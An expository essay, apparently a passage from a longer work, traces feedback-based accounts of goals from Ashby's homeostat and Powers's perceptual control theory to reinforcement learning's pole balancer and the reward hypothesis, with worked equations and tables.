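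Some of this behavior came from separate routines rather than ultrastability. One backed the robot away when it bumped into the lamp, and another returned it to a set distance when it strayed too far. In many of its other solutions, the robot simply spun on the spot, which is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. Battle calls these solutions degenerate and says he was more interested in goal-seeking ones. But his preference for orbits was not built into the robot's limits, so a robot spinning under enough light met its standard exactly as well as an orbiting one.

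Di Paolo chose different limits for a simulated robot, whose neurons change their connections when their own activity becomes too high or too low. He used simulated evolution to select robots that steered towards a light and kept their neurons' activity steady. Their sensors were in the normal positions throughout this selection. When he swapped the left and right sensors, a robot at first steered wrongly and its neurons left their limits, but its connections then changed until it approached the light again. The limits apply only to neural activity, and they led the robot back to the light only because selection had linked steady activity to good steering.

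### What can change the limits

In the homeostat's fast loop, currents in the coils respond to any deviation from the central position. In its slow loop, switches act when a deviation passes the 45-degree limit. The central position and the limit are the loops' standards, which a person can change but the machine cannot.

An ultrastable machine can seem to have a new goal when only its sensor has changed and its limits are the same. Ashby imagines such a machine, which rewires itself whenever its own variables leave the range from 0 to 10. A sensor measures some outside quantity, A, and sends the machine the value 5A − 20. That value lies between 0 and 10 only while A lies between 4 and 6, so the machine will change its wiring until it holds A near 5. If somebody replaces the sensor with one that sends 5A + 5, the same machine will hold A near 0.

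Ashby used the homeostat's limits, without changing them, to train it to give a response he had chosen. He pushed the magnet of unit 1, and whenever unit 2 moved the same way, he forced unit 3 past its limit. After two such "punishments", unit 2 moved the opposite way and continued to do so in later tests.

Mowrer's rat is a harder case because by the tenth trial it seems to have acquired a new goal, reaching the pedal, which in one sense it derived from an old one. But Ashby's mechanism stores a set of links that lead from shock to the right movement, not a standard for being at the pedal. If Mowrer had moved the pedal across the box, a rat that worked purely like a homeostat would have gone to the old place, received more shocks and begun a new random search. A rat that held "reach the pedal" as a reference value could have looked for the pedal and gone to it.

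Ashby attributes the limits in animals to genes and natural selection. He lists six things that heredity would have to specify, including which variables are essential and how the thresholds for rewiring relate to the limits of survival. Everything else could come from repeating the same parts and letting them search, so heredity would have to specify much less than every connection. He argues that this arrangement could evolve gradually, since even one well-placed switch might help an animal live.

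Di Paolo questions the idea of an essential variable by asking how such a variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense it is essential if the animal survives. Ashby would reply that the wiring has to change before the variable reaches its fatal limit. That answers the question, but it means there are two sets of limits, and only the inner set triggers a change in the wiring. Nothing in the mechanism ensures that the inner limits are in the right place. A tasteless poison kills because it pushes no variable past the point at which the animal's behaviour would change. Ashby also cites a seven-year-old girl who had felt no pain since birth. As a small child she crawled on rocks until her hands and knees were torn, and several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove.

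William Powers later called this kind of trial-and-error change "reorganization" in a theory of human behaviour that he and two colleagues set out in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (1960), which cites Ashby's book. In the homeostat, at least, the search changes how the machine meets a standard but not the standard itself. Letting the error change the standard would defeat the purpose, as it would in a thermostat that sets its own dial. If the switches could also move the relays from 45 degrees to 90, a search might end with the magnets still far from the centre.

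## Powers's control hierarchy: goals set by other goals

An operator sets the homeostat's limits, just as somebody sets a thermostat's target temperature. William Powers thought that inside a person, another feedback loop sets the target. A driver's target speed, for example, would be the output of a loop that controls something more general, such as the time of arrival. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, report that Powers was a control engineer who had worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War. He developed the idea with R. K. Clark and R. L. McFarland in the 1950s, and the three published it in 1960. His book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* followed in 1973. The title sums up what supporters now call perceptual control theory, the idea that people act to keep what they perceive near a reference value.

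### Steady perceptions and varying actions

Let p be a perception, meaning a signal in the nervous system that stands for some quantity, such as the position of a car in its lane. Let r be its reference value, o the effect of the person's action on p, and d the combined effect of everything else. In suitable units:

p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

Together these give p = (G·r + d) / (1 + G), which is the heated-room equation with d in place of the outside temperature. With a gain of 100 and a reference value of 10, the loop settles as follows.

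| Disturbance d | Action o | Perception p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.95 | 9.95 |
| 0 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| −5 | 14.85 | 9.85 |

The action triples between the top row and the bottom row, while the perception changes by one per cent. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, Powers argues that psychologists had wrongly measured actions, which have to vary, and overlooked the perceptions that the actions kept steady.

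For example, *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) cites experiments from the 1980s in which rats got all their food by pressing a lever. The rats kept eating 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000. A rat that ate 20 grams therefore went from 400 presses a day to 20,000 when the requirement was highest. If food simply strengthened the habit of pressing, the rats should have pressed less as each press produced less food.

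The equations also show how an experimenter can be misled. At high gain, o is close to r − d, so a graph of action against disturbance is nearly a straight line. Its slope is −0.99 with a gain of 100 and −0.98 with a gain of 50, so it shows almost nothing about the acting system. But if each unit of action had twice the effect on the perception, the line would be about half as steep. An experimenter who mistook this line for a law of the animal's responses would mostly have measured the animal's surroundings. Powers and colleagues call this mistake the "behavioural illusion".

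### Finding out what somebody is controlling

An observer can easily mistake a system's goal, as when a torpedo chases a noisemaker. Powers proposed a test for such cases. The observer guesses which quantity the system is controlling, works out from physics how far a disturbance would shift it if the system did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the quantity shifts much less than predicted, the guess is probably right.

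Powers imagines a soldier at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram would lift a limp arm by about 30 degrees. If the soldier's arm moves only one degree, its angle is probably a controlled variable. By the formula above, reducing 30 degrees to one takes a gain of 29. The observer must also check that the system senses the quantity, by blocking that sensing and seeing whether the resistance stops. A compass needle also resists a push, but the physical prediction already includes the magnetic force on it, so the needle moves as far as predicted.

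The test can give surprising results. When a researcher played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near some beavers, they piled mud on it. Powers and colleagues conclude that beavers control the sound of running water, among other things. Someone who had watched them only at a leaking dam might reasonably have thought they were controlling the leak.

In 1978, Powers reported tracking experiments that measured such control precisely. A practised subject moved a stick to hold a bar of light level with a row of dots on a screen. The computer set the bar's height by adding a slowly varying random number to the stick's position. The subject could see the bar but not the random number. Over a typical one-minute run, the bar strayed from its target position by about 2 per cent of the screen's range. The correlation between the stick and the random number was normally above 0.99. The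 correlation between the stick and the bar was normally below 0.1, even though the bar was the subject's only guide, because the subject was keeping it nearly still.

Another experiment used four bars, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved all of them, two in one direction and two in the other, and the subject picked one to hold steady. The chosen bar moved five to ten times less than it would have if the stick's movements had been unrelated to its disturbance. Over long runs, the other three moved about as much as chance predicted. When a strip of card covered the chosen bar, the subject could no longer control it, but covering the others had no effect. From the bars' movements, a computer can work out which goal somebody has picked. Choosing a bar also served another goal, because the subjects had agreed to hold one steady.

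Powers and colleagues also fitted a single-loop model to the movements of a person who followed a moving target with a mouse for a minute. The person's error was 10 per cent of the target's range, but the model differed from the person by only 3.6 per cent, so it must have reproduced some of the person's mistakes. The model needed a delay of roughly an eighth of a second between seeing and moving, without which the difference rose to 6 per cent. For tasks like this, the evidence for a feedback loop is very good.

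### Stacking the loops

The need for a hierarchy first became clear from the spinal cord's stretch reflex, which resists any change in a muscle's length. If the brain moved an arm by directly contracting its muscles, the reflexes would oppose the movement. Powers and colleagues argue that the simplest solution is for the brain to change the reflex's reference value, so that the reflex itself moves the arm. Their theory extends this arrangement to every level. The output of each higher loop is a reference value for loops below it, and only the lowest loops act on the muscles.

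A woman leaves home at half past two for a three o'clock appointment 30 kilometres away, so she needs to average 60 kilometres an hour. Traffic holds her to 6 kilometres in the first ten minutes. She now has 24 kilometres to cover in twenty minutes and needs to average 72 kilometres an hour.

| What she perceives | Reference value | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she is keeping her word | Do as promised | Something more general, such as the kind of person she means to be |
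| Expected time of arrival | Three o'clock | Her concern to keep her word |
| Speed | 60 km/h, then 72 | The expected time of arrival |
| Pressure of her foot on the pedal | More on a hill, less on the flat | The speed |
| Tension in her calf | Changes from moment to moment | The pressure on the pedal |

Reading up the table shows why she does something, and reading down shows how. A hill disturbs her speed, so her goal for the pedal changes while her goal for speed stays the same. Traffic disturbs her arrival, so her goal for speed changes but her goal for arrival does not. If the clinic moves the appointment to four, every goal below the appointment can change. The driver who slowed down in the snow fits the same pattern.

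The imagined soldier shows how an observer could detect a second level. An officer orders him to point at a helicopter, so he now controls the gap between the direction of his arm and the direction of the helicopter. Let a be the arm's angle and h the helicopter's, both zero at first, and give both loops a gain of 29. The higher loop sets the arm's reference value, r, at 29(h − a). The lower loop moves the arm towards r, as before. The arrangement settles at these values:

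| Disturbance | Reference value for the arm | Angle of the arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push that would lift a limp arm 30 degrees | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The helicopter climbs 30 degrees | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |

The two disturbances are the same size, but the push hardly changes the arm's goal, while the helicopter changes it by 30 degrees. If a lower goal stays the same when somebody disturbs the lower variable but changes when they disturb the higher one, the observer has good reason to think that a higher loop is setting it. The higher loop has to be slower, or it would keep resetting the arm's goal before the arm could reach it.

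The 1960 papers describe simple demonstrations meant to show this difference in speed. In one, a person holds out an arm, with instructions to swing it down on feeling a push. When someone pushes the arm sharply downwards, it springs back up before it swings down. According to the theory, the reflex has corrected the error before the slower loop can give it a new goal. In another demonstration, a person follows someone else's finger round a circle about once a second. When the finger suddenly stops, the follower carries on for nearly half a second. The delays fit a hierarchy, although other theories could also explain why the brain takes longer to respond to a complicated pattern than to a push.

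Those papers proposed six levels, from muscle reflexes up to perceptions of whole systems, such as a personality or a government. By 2011 there were eleven levels, which Powers and colleagues describe as tentative, especially the highest. The evidence is strongest for the lowest levels, where an experimenter can push a person's arm. Higher-level perceptions, such as a person's idea of physics, are harder to disturb so directly.

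The 1960 papers also suggest where a goal's content comes from. In their model, every loop records its own past perceptions, and a higher loop sets a goal by selecting one of these recordings. A goal would then be a copy of something the person once perceived, or a new combination of such copies. If the recording goes to the higher loop as though it were a present perception, the person imagines reaching the goal but does not act. This model goes further than Ashby's machine, which could reach a limit but could not picture an outcome. The three men admitted that neither they nor anyone else understood how the brain makes the recordings.

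### How a hierarchy gets built

People have to learn some control loops, such as one for arriving on time. To explain how they do this, Powers and his colleagues adapted ultrastability, the trial-and-error rewiring of Ashby's homeostat, into a process they called reorganization. They proposed an inherited system that monitors the bodily states on which life depends and compares them with reference values fixed by genes. When a state departs from its reference value, the system makes random changes to the brain's connections, at a rate roughly proportional to the error. As the error falls, the changes slow down, and the brain tends to keep whatever arrangement it has by then. In this account, bad outcomes disrupt behaviour and good outcomes leave it alone, whereas learning theories of the time held that good outcomes strengthen it.

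In the 1960 model, unlike in the homeostat, the random changes can also alter the reference values of the highest learned loops. The third and fourth questions about loops therefore have answers inside the system. Reorganization can change a goal, and the criterion is whether bodily errors fall. A boy who keeps missing supper because he comes home late might, after enough hungry evenings, come to care about being on time. His bodily reference values stay as he inherited them.

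For a long time nobody had shown that this could work. Powers (2009), in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, admits that for twenty years the theory rested on the assumption that random changes would fix an error before the animal died. He compares this to how people once resolved every difficulty by appealing to God's will. Ashby's figures for a search in which everything must succeed at once gave reason to doubt the assumption.

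The solution came from a 1980 book about the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in a straight line and then tumbles into a random new direction. The bacterium delays its next tumble if the concentration of food is rising and tumbles immediately if it is falling, so it spends most of its time swimming toward food even though it can't steer. Powers applied the same rule to the connections in a control system. The system keeps adjusting all their strengths, each at its own steady rate, as long as the error is falling. When the error starts to rise, the system picks new rates at random. In one model with only two strengths to adjust, this was 50 to 70 times as efficient as jumping between random settings, and the advantage grows with the number of strengths.

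Powers then simulated an arm with 14 joint angles and 14 loops. At the start, every loop affected every joint, so there were 196 connections and a lot of interference. The search removed most of the unwanted connections, until each loop could control its own joint without disturbing the rest.

That improves on the homeostat, but the new rule works only if a small step towards a good arrangement reduces the error a little, which doesn't happen in Ashby's hardest case. Without that reduction, the system can't detect that it is going the right way. Powers accepts that the method probably depends on some properties of the environment and that nobody yet knows which. In the simulation, each loop began with a joint angle to control, and the search only had to find out how to control it. The simulation therefore supports reorganization as an account of learning a skill. It doesn't show that random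 changes can give a system a new goal, which the story of the boy and his supper requires.

### Keeping a goal and giving it up

In 1960, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed another feedback theory in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, which built up action from "test-operate-test-exit" units. A carpenter tests whether a nail is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, tests it again, and stops when it is. Such units can contain smaller ones, since hitting the nail involves raising the hammer and bringing it down. A unit ends when its test succeeds, whereas a loop in Powers's theory keeps controlling its variable for as long as it has a reference value. Because it has an exit, the unit naturally describes goals that people finish, but people also abandon goals they haven't reached.

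The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier tried to explain this with a second loop. They too arranged goals in a hierarchy. *Optimizing free will*, an ISSEP essay by a psychologist influenced by their work, gives "be a forgiving person" as an example of a high-level goal. Carver and Scheier's first loop compares a person's position with the goal. The second compares how fast the person is closing the gap with how fast they expected to, and the person experiences the difference as feeling good or bad. A student with 90 pages of a thesis left feels good if they are writing three a day instead of the expected two, while a student with only five pages left feels bad if they have written nothing all week.

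Because the second loop is also a control loop, progress can be too fast as well as too slow. Carver and Scheier therefore expected people who are ahead of schedule to ease off, or "coast", and attend to something else. When progress is too slow, people try harder, and if the trouble continues, they judge their chances of success. They keep trying if they still expect to succeed. Otherwise, they withdraw their effort and may drop the goal or replace it with an easier one. Distress is worst when a person expects to fail at a goal but can't let go of it because a higher goal depends on it.

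Studies of people pursuing several goals at once support parts of this account. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (2007) reports a diary study and two experiments on when people increase their effort, coast, quit or switch to another goal. In its model, the choice depends on people's feelings about past progress and on how near the goal is, both of which act by changing their expectations of success. The same kind of feeling could have opposite effects on behavior, so good feelings do not always lead to coasting.

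Other work suggests that speed is not the only thing that matters. *A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making* models motivation as depending on the distance left, the time left, and the rate of progress needed to finish on time. For the late driver, those were 24 kilometres, 20 minutes and 72 kilometres an hour. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, found that people also stick with a goal because of the progress they have already made. Participants in their experiment stayed with a goal after conditions had changed, and did worse as a result. They explain this with a quantity like momentum, which builds up with each success on the way and makes the person slow to change direction. A loop that used only the present gap and speed would keep no record of those earlier successes.

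The structure of a person's goals seems to matter too. *The Structure of Goals* reports two studies that measured how far people's goals formed a hierarchy, judged by whether the motives behind them were internal or external. A frustrating event was less likely to increase the desire to quit in people with more hierarchical goals, and bad news about progress affected only people without such a hierarchy. That fits the idea that higher goals maintain lower ones. But the studies compared people who already differed, so some other difference between them may explain both the hierarchy and the persistence.

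### Why people set themselves harder goals

A runner who meets her target of 50 minutes for ten kilometres will often aim for 49 the next time. The psychologist Albert Bandura thought this was a serious problem for feedback theories of motivation. When she ran 50 minutes, her error fell to zero. If people acted only to reduce errors, she would have no reason to go on, and on days when she fell short, she could most easily remove the error by relaxing the target. Instead, she creates a new error by setting a harder target, then works to remove it. Bandura concluded that people motivate themselves by looking ahead, and that feedback only helps them reduce the errors they have already created by setting targets.

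Control theorists reply that a higher loop sets the harder target. Perhaps the runner controls her rate of improvement, with a reference value of one minute a season. When a new season starts and her target is still 50, she can expect no improvement, so the higher loop has an error, which it removes by changing the target to 49. The soldier's arm likewise had no error until the helicopter moved and the higher loop gave it a new reference value. Bandura's objection therefore works only against a theory with a single loop, because a system with two can create an error at one level to reduce an error at another.

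This shows that a feedback system could raise its own goals, but not that the runner raises hers this way. The reply is a little too easy, because whenever somebody raises, keeps or drops a goal, a theorist can add a higher loop afterwards that would have produced that result. A fixed rule such as "aim for one minute less than your last time" would also have given her a target of 49, without any higher error.

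Powers's test could separate these explanations. If the runner is controlling her rank in her club, she should choose a harder target when her rivals get faster and keep the same one when they don't. If she is controlling her improvement, a new pair of shoes that takes a minute off her time should satisfy her for the season. If she is following the fixed rule, she will take another minute off her target in either case. The soldier's higher goal is convincing because the helicopter can move independently of his arm. An explanation of ambition likewise needs a higher variable that the theorist has named in advance and can disturb separately. Until it has one, I think the reply mostly replaces Bandura's question about the runner's target with the same question about her standard for improvement.

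Mansell and Carey, who favour Powers's theory, cite experiments against Bandura's claim that self-efficacy, a person's confidence in being able to do a task, improves performance. Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, suspected that the effect often runs the other way, since people who do well become confident. He also reasoned from control theory that confident people might pay less attention to their errors. When he and his colleagues manipulated people's confidence in an analytical game, higher confidence led to worse performance, and later work repeated the result. This is evidence that errors drive effort, but it doesn't show what makes people choose a harder goal, because overconfidence could reduce effort regardless of what had set the goal.

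### New goals from old conflicts

In Powers's hierarchy, general goals set more specific ones, but the psychologist Mark Muraven has proposed that children's goals develop in the opposite direction. In his GOLDY model (short for "goal dynamics"), described in a 2025 preprint, children start with a few simple innate goals, and abstract goals develop from the conflicts between them. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017), which cites Powers, had already argued that such conflict could be useful. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) put several innate goals at the top of a hierarchy of feedback loops, whereas GOLDY has innate goals at the bottom, and Muraven suggests that there may be no top-level goals.

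The equations for a single loop show why conflict between loops wastes so much effort. Suppose an infant has one loop whose goal is to be 0 metres from its mother and another whose goal is to be 4 metres away, where the toys are. If both have a gain of 100 and act on the same distance, the infant settles at about 2 metres. The loop for closeness pulls inwards with a strength of 199, the loop for exploring pulls outwards with a strength of 201, and neither reaches its goal. Powers and colleagues describe this as the usual result when two higher loops send opposing reference values to the same lower loop. The lower loop is working properly, so adjusting it won't resolve the conflict.

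*Creating Complex Goals*, Muraven's summary of the model, assumes that a person can pursue only one goal at a time and that innate needs are never satisfied for long. In his example, an infant increasingly needs to explore while in its mother's arms, and increasingly needs to be close to her while on the floor. It keeps going back and forth instead of stopping halfway, and makes no progress. Mansell and Carey use almost the same example for Powers's theory, and suggest that reorganization might lead the child to balance safety and exploring.

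On Muraven's account, the infant finds a better solution. It has learned by association that its mother's smile goes with her touch, so a smile from across the room partly satisfies its need for closeness while it plays. Seeking the smile then becomes a goal in its own right. Further conflicts lead to more abstract goals, such as spoken approval, good grades and acceptance by society. Children find these solutions by chance, by copying others or by instruction, and tend to drop the ones that make matters worse. So of two children who start with the same needs, one may take up reading and the other sport. Muraven thinks that an artificial agent could develop goals in the same way. He expects its competing needs to stop it from pursuing only one goal, but he also calls the process chaotic and its outcomes hard to predict.

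The infant in this example may not have a new goal. Ashby imagined a machine that appeared to change its goal when somebody had only replaced its sensor, and the infant's need for closeness may likewise have gained a sensor for smiles in addition to its sensor for touch. Powers's test suggests a way to find out. If an infant already in its mother's arms still works to get a smile, the smile probably has its own reference value. If the infant seeks smiles only when she is out of reach, they are probably just another way of being close to her.

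*Creating Complex Goals* supports its list of innate needs with research into infants' attachment and exploration, but it reports no experiment or simulation in which conflict produces a new goal. Muraven suggests that conflict may peak at certain ages, which could explain when new goals appear. Researchers could test this if they measured conflict separately from the goals. They would also have to rule out a simpler explanation, that infants come to seek smiles because smiles have often accompanied being held, whether or not two of their needs conflicted.

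## The pole balancer: from holding a set value to maximising reward

Powers's loops keep perceptions near reference values. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total of some number, which need not measure distance from a target. The idea came partly from control engineering and partly from an unusual theory of the neuron. Both influenced work on one task, balancing a pole on a cart. The pole is hinged to the top of the cart, which runs along a short track. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling and the cart from hitting the ends of the track.

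### With a model of the pole

An engineer who knows the equations of the cart and pole can work out the right pushes in advance. A standard method gives each deviation a penalty equal to its square, adds a penalty for the effort of pushing, and finds the rule with the lowest total penalty. Engineers call this rule a linear-quadratic regulator. "Linear" means that effects are proportional to their causes, which is nearly true when the pole is close to upright.

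Take a simplified pole described by one number, its lean x. Left alone, the lean grows by half at each step. A push u adds to it, so the next lean is 1.5x + u. Let each step cost x² + 2u². Nobody could compare every endless sequence of pushes, but in the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman found a way to avoid it. The lowest total cost from here is the cost of one step plus the lowest total cost from wherever that step leads, with the step chosen to make this sum as small as possible. If C(x) is the lowest total cost from a lean of x:

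C(x) = the minimum over u of [x² + 2u² + C(1.5x + u)]

C appears on both sides, so the formula works as a test for a guess. Suppose C(x) is 4x². The bracket is then smallest when u is −x, a push equal and opposite to the lean, which halves the lean. The step costs 3x², everything after it costs 4(0.5x)², or x², and the total is 4x², as guessed. Other fixed rules do worse from a starting lean of 1:

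| Push per unit of lean | Lean after one step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Grows without limit |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

The best rule is ordinary negative feedback, with upright as the reference value and a gain of 1. Somebody had to pick the gain for the heated room, but here it follows from the penalties. If there were no penalty for pushing, the best gain would be 1.5, which removes the lean in one step. However large that penalty becomes, the best gain stays above 0.83, because pushing less would save less effort now than it would add later.

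For the full task, the push depends on the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. The engineer supplies the target, the equations, and how heavily to penalise lean relative to effort. As Barto, Sutton and Watkins point out, someone with an accurate model can solve tasks with delayed consequences by dynamic programming, the family of methods built on Bellman's formula. The problem is harder without such a model.

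### With nothing but a failure signal

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a controller that received the four measurements and a signal, which was −1 when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track and 0 at all other times. The controller had no equations or target angle, and it could only push left or right with a fixed force.

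A fall usually comes after many pushes, and the signal does not show which of them caused it. BOXES, an earlier program that Donald Michie and Roger Chambers published in 1968, had a simple way to divide responsibility among the pushes. It split the possible measurements into regions, or boxes, and stored a push for each, chosen at random at first. *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* (Politis and Licata, 1983) describes how the program revised these pushes. A clock in each box measured the time from the program's entry into that box until the fall. The program then reversed the push in every box it had entered, tried again, and kept whichever push had led to the longer time. Because it learned only when it failed, its learning slowed as it improved.

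Barto and colleagues also used regions, 162 of them, but had two elements learn at once. The "associative search element" learned which way to push in each region. It held the agent's policy, the rule for choosing actions from what the agent observes. The "adaptive critic element" learned to predict failure. It held a value function, an estimate of the future reward expected from each state. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, here −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Training aims to make the total reward as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a fall on the next step counts as −1, a fall one step after that as −0.9, and a fall fifty steps after the next step as about −0.005.

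The critic learns from the difference between successive predictions. If the agent goes from state s to state s′ and receives r, the prediction error is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a push takes the pole from a region with a value of −0.5 to one with a value of −0.2. The pole hasn't fallen, so r is 0, and δ is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.5, or +0.32. The critic raises its estimate for the first region part of the way from −0.5 to −0.18. The other element makes the same push more likely in that region. It also makes the pushes it made in the last few regions more likely, with smaller increases for older pushes.

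| What happens | r | V(s) | V(s′) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pole moves to a safer region | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.32 |
| It moves to a more dangerous region | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| It falls from a region with a value of 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| It falls from a region with a value of −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The critic helps because it lets the agent learn even when the pole hasn't fallen, as in the first two rows. Unlike a thermostat's error, δ measures how far the outcome departed from the prediction. In the last row, the critic predicted the fall exactly, so δ is zero even though the pole fell.

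In Barto's own simulation of BOXES, Politis and Licata report, the program lasted about 4,000 steps on average after about 100 trials. The two-element learner managed more than 60,000 steps before its hundredth trial was over. At fifty steps a second, that is 80 seconds against 20 minutes. (Michie and Chambers's original program did reach 72,000 steps, after 600 trials.)

Politis and Licata, two radar engineers, wrote their own simulation. In a typical run, their pole stayed up for more than 10,000 steps on the 28th trial. But they reported an error in the original program, and after they corrected it, the learner could not learn because the pole reached its limit within a single step. They solved this by lengthening the pole from 0.25 metres to 10. A longer pole falls more slowly, so their success supports the method on an easier problem. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking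 in Robotics*, later trained the learner with a one-metre pole and typically needed about 70 trials to reach 10,000 steps. Their result is not independent, because two of the three had designed the method.

That later work also tested whether the learner, unlike Ashby's homeostat, could keep an old solution while it learned a new one. Selfridge and colleagues made one push stronger than the other, roughly as if they had tilted the track, and then reversed the bias. At first, training under one bias spoiled performance under the other. After several reversals, with training after each, the learner could balance the pole under both. Earlier training helped with other changes too. The learner failed more than 250 times before it succeeded on a two-metre track, but only 82 times in all when it began on a 4.8-metre track that the researchers shortened in stages.

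### Klopf's neurons

Barto and Sutton had begun this work to assess a theory by A. Harry Klopf, a US Air Force physiologist. Klopf (1972) called it a "heterostatic theory" in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*. Barto and Sutton (1981) explain in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* that he rejected the common view that living things aim for homeostasis. He proposed that an organism aims for "heterostasis", in which some internal variable is as high as it can be.

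Klopf applied this to single neurons. After a neuron fires, there is a delay of a few hundred milliseconds or more. If further excitation arrives within a second or so, the neuron strengthens the excitatory connections that made it fire. If inhibition arrives, it strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active at the time. Excitation therefore works as a reward and inhibition as a punishment. Intelligent behaviour would come from a great many such neurons, each acting to increase its own excitation and reduce its own inhibition.

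Klopf's theory also separates an animal's goals from its survival. An individual animal may directly seek more of certain sensations and survive as a side effect. This side effect is not accidental, because evolution favours animals whose goals tend to keep them alive. Klopf's view is better than Ashby's at explaining why an animal eats sugar until it is ill, but less useful for explaining why breathing speeds up and slows down to match demand. Barto and Sutton accept that animals also have equilibrium-seeking mechanisms.

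They gave Klopf their "deepest thanks" for his ideas, and Sutton and Barto (2016) dedicated the draft second edition of their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, to his memory. But they never claimed to have shown that he was right about neurons. They called their components "adaptive elements" because they thought a detailed neural model premature. They also argued that optimisation, like homeostasis, was too narrow an account of learning. In Klopf's neuron, excitation and inhibition in general serve as the reward, but they eventually gave their elements a separate input line for reinforcement, which means somebody has to decide what signal to send through it.

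### Set points as a special case

A designer can turn a set point into a reward. For a room with its dial at 20, the reward could be −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature. This is 0 at 20 degrees, −1 at 19 or 21, and −25 at 25, so an agent that maximises it will hold the room at 20 if it can. If the reward also subtracts h²/9 for supplying h units of heat, the agent will stop short of 20. The best steady temperature is 19 when it is 10 degrees outside, and 18 when it is 0 outside. The heated room settled at the same temperatures with a gain of 9, so the shortfall that looked like a defect of that loop is also the best compromise under this reward.

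Converting the error into a reward loses information. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has an error of +1 at 19 degrees and −1 at 21, and the sign shows whether to add or reduce heat. The reward is −1 at both temperatures. An agent that receives only the reward has to try more heat or less and see what happens, which is why reinforcement learning needs exploration and a thermostat doesn't.

If the reward is T itself, every extra degree increases it, so the agent turns the heater up to its maximum. The limits of the equipment determine where the temperature settles, if it settles at all, and a stronger heater would raise that point. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) make the same distinction between tracking problems, where a system follows a reference, and optimisation problems, where it makes some measure of its behaviour as large or as small as possible. Barto and Sutton had earlier distinguished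 searches in which the searcher can recognise what it is looking for from searches in which it cannot. A thermostat at 20 degrees has no error left to correct, but an agent that has reached its highest reward so far may lack the information to determine whether a higher one exists.

The pole balancer lies between a thermostat and Ashby's machine. Its reward is 0 everywhere inside the limits, so no angle is better than another as long as the pole stays up. In this respect it is more like Ashby's machine. Unlike that machine, it can learn without passing a limit, because it uses the critic's predictions to adjust its actions well before the pole falls.

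### Can a reward express every goal?

In 2004, Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. If it is true, a designer who can state a goal can state it as a reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues tested a strict version of the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising reward. They considered only Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and what the agent does there, not on how it arrived. They specified tasks by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking the paths an agent might take. For each method, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient procedures that determine whether a suitable Markov reward exists for a given task and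 construct one if it does.

For example, a robot patrols two corridors in turn, and its owner wants it to keep to the same side in both, whether left or right. A Markov reward needs four numbers, one for each side of each corridor. Suppose left earns 3 in the first corridor and 2 in the second, while right earns 1 and 4.

| Side in first corridor | Side in second corridor | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
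|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 5 | Yes |
| Right | Right | 5 | Yes |
| Left | Right | 7 | No |
| Right | Left | 3 | No |

Changing the numbers doesn't help. The two acceptable policies use each of the four numbers once between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs always have the same total. Both acceptable policies therefore can't beat both unacceptable ones. (Discounting changes how much each corridor counts, but the totals still match.)

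The owner can solve this by adding the last side used to the state and rewarding the robot when the two sides match. The example is therefore consistent with Sutton's broader claim, but it shows that even a perfectly clear goal may be impossible to express as a reward until someone gives the agent the right kind of memory.

Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), asked what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between them. Four of their conditions are the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down in the 1940s:

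- Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- Preferences do not run in a circle.
- Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference between them.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

The remaining condition is that putting the same first step before two futures must scale the difference between them by a fixed factor, which becomes the discount. Bowling and colleagues say their result neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis, since people may disagree about whether every goal meets the conditions.

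Many human goals seem not to fit on a single scale of reward. Someone may be unable to rank being a good parent against being a good musician, and may also deny that the two are equally good. A hospital may refuse to accept one avoidable death, however many hours that would save. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward cannot represent goals that are incomparable or that have no common measure. A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that anybody who has to act will end up making such trades, and that it is better to make them openly. That argument supports adopting a ranking, but it doesn't show that the person already had one.

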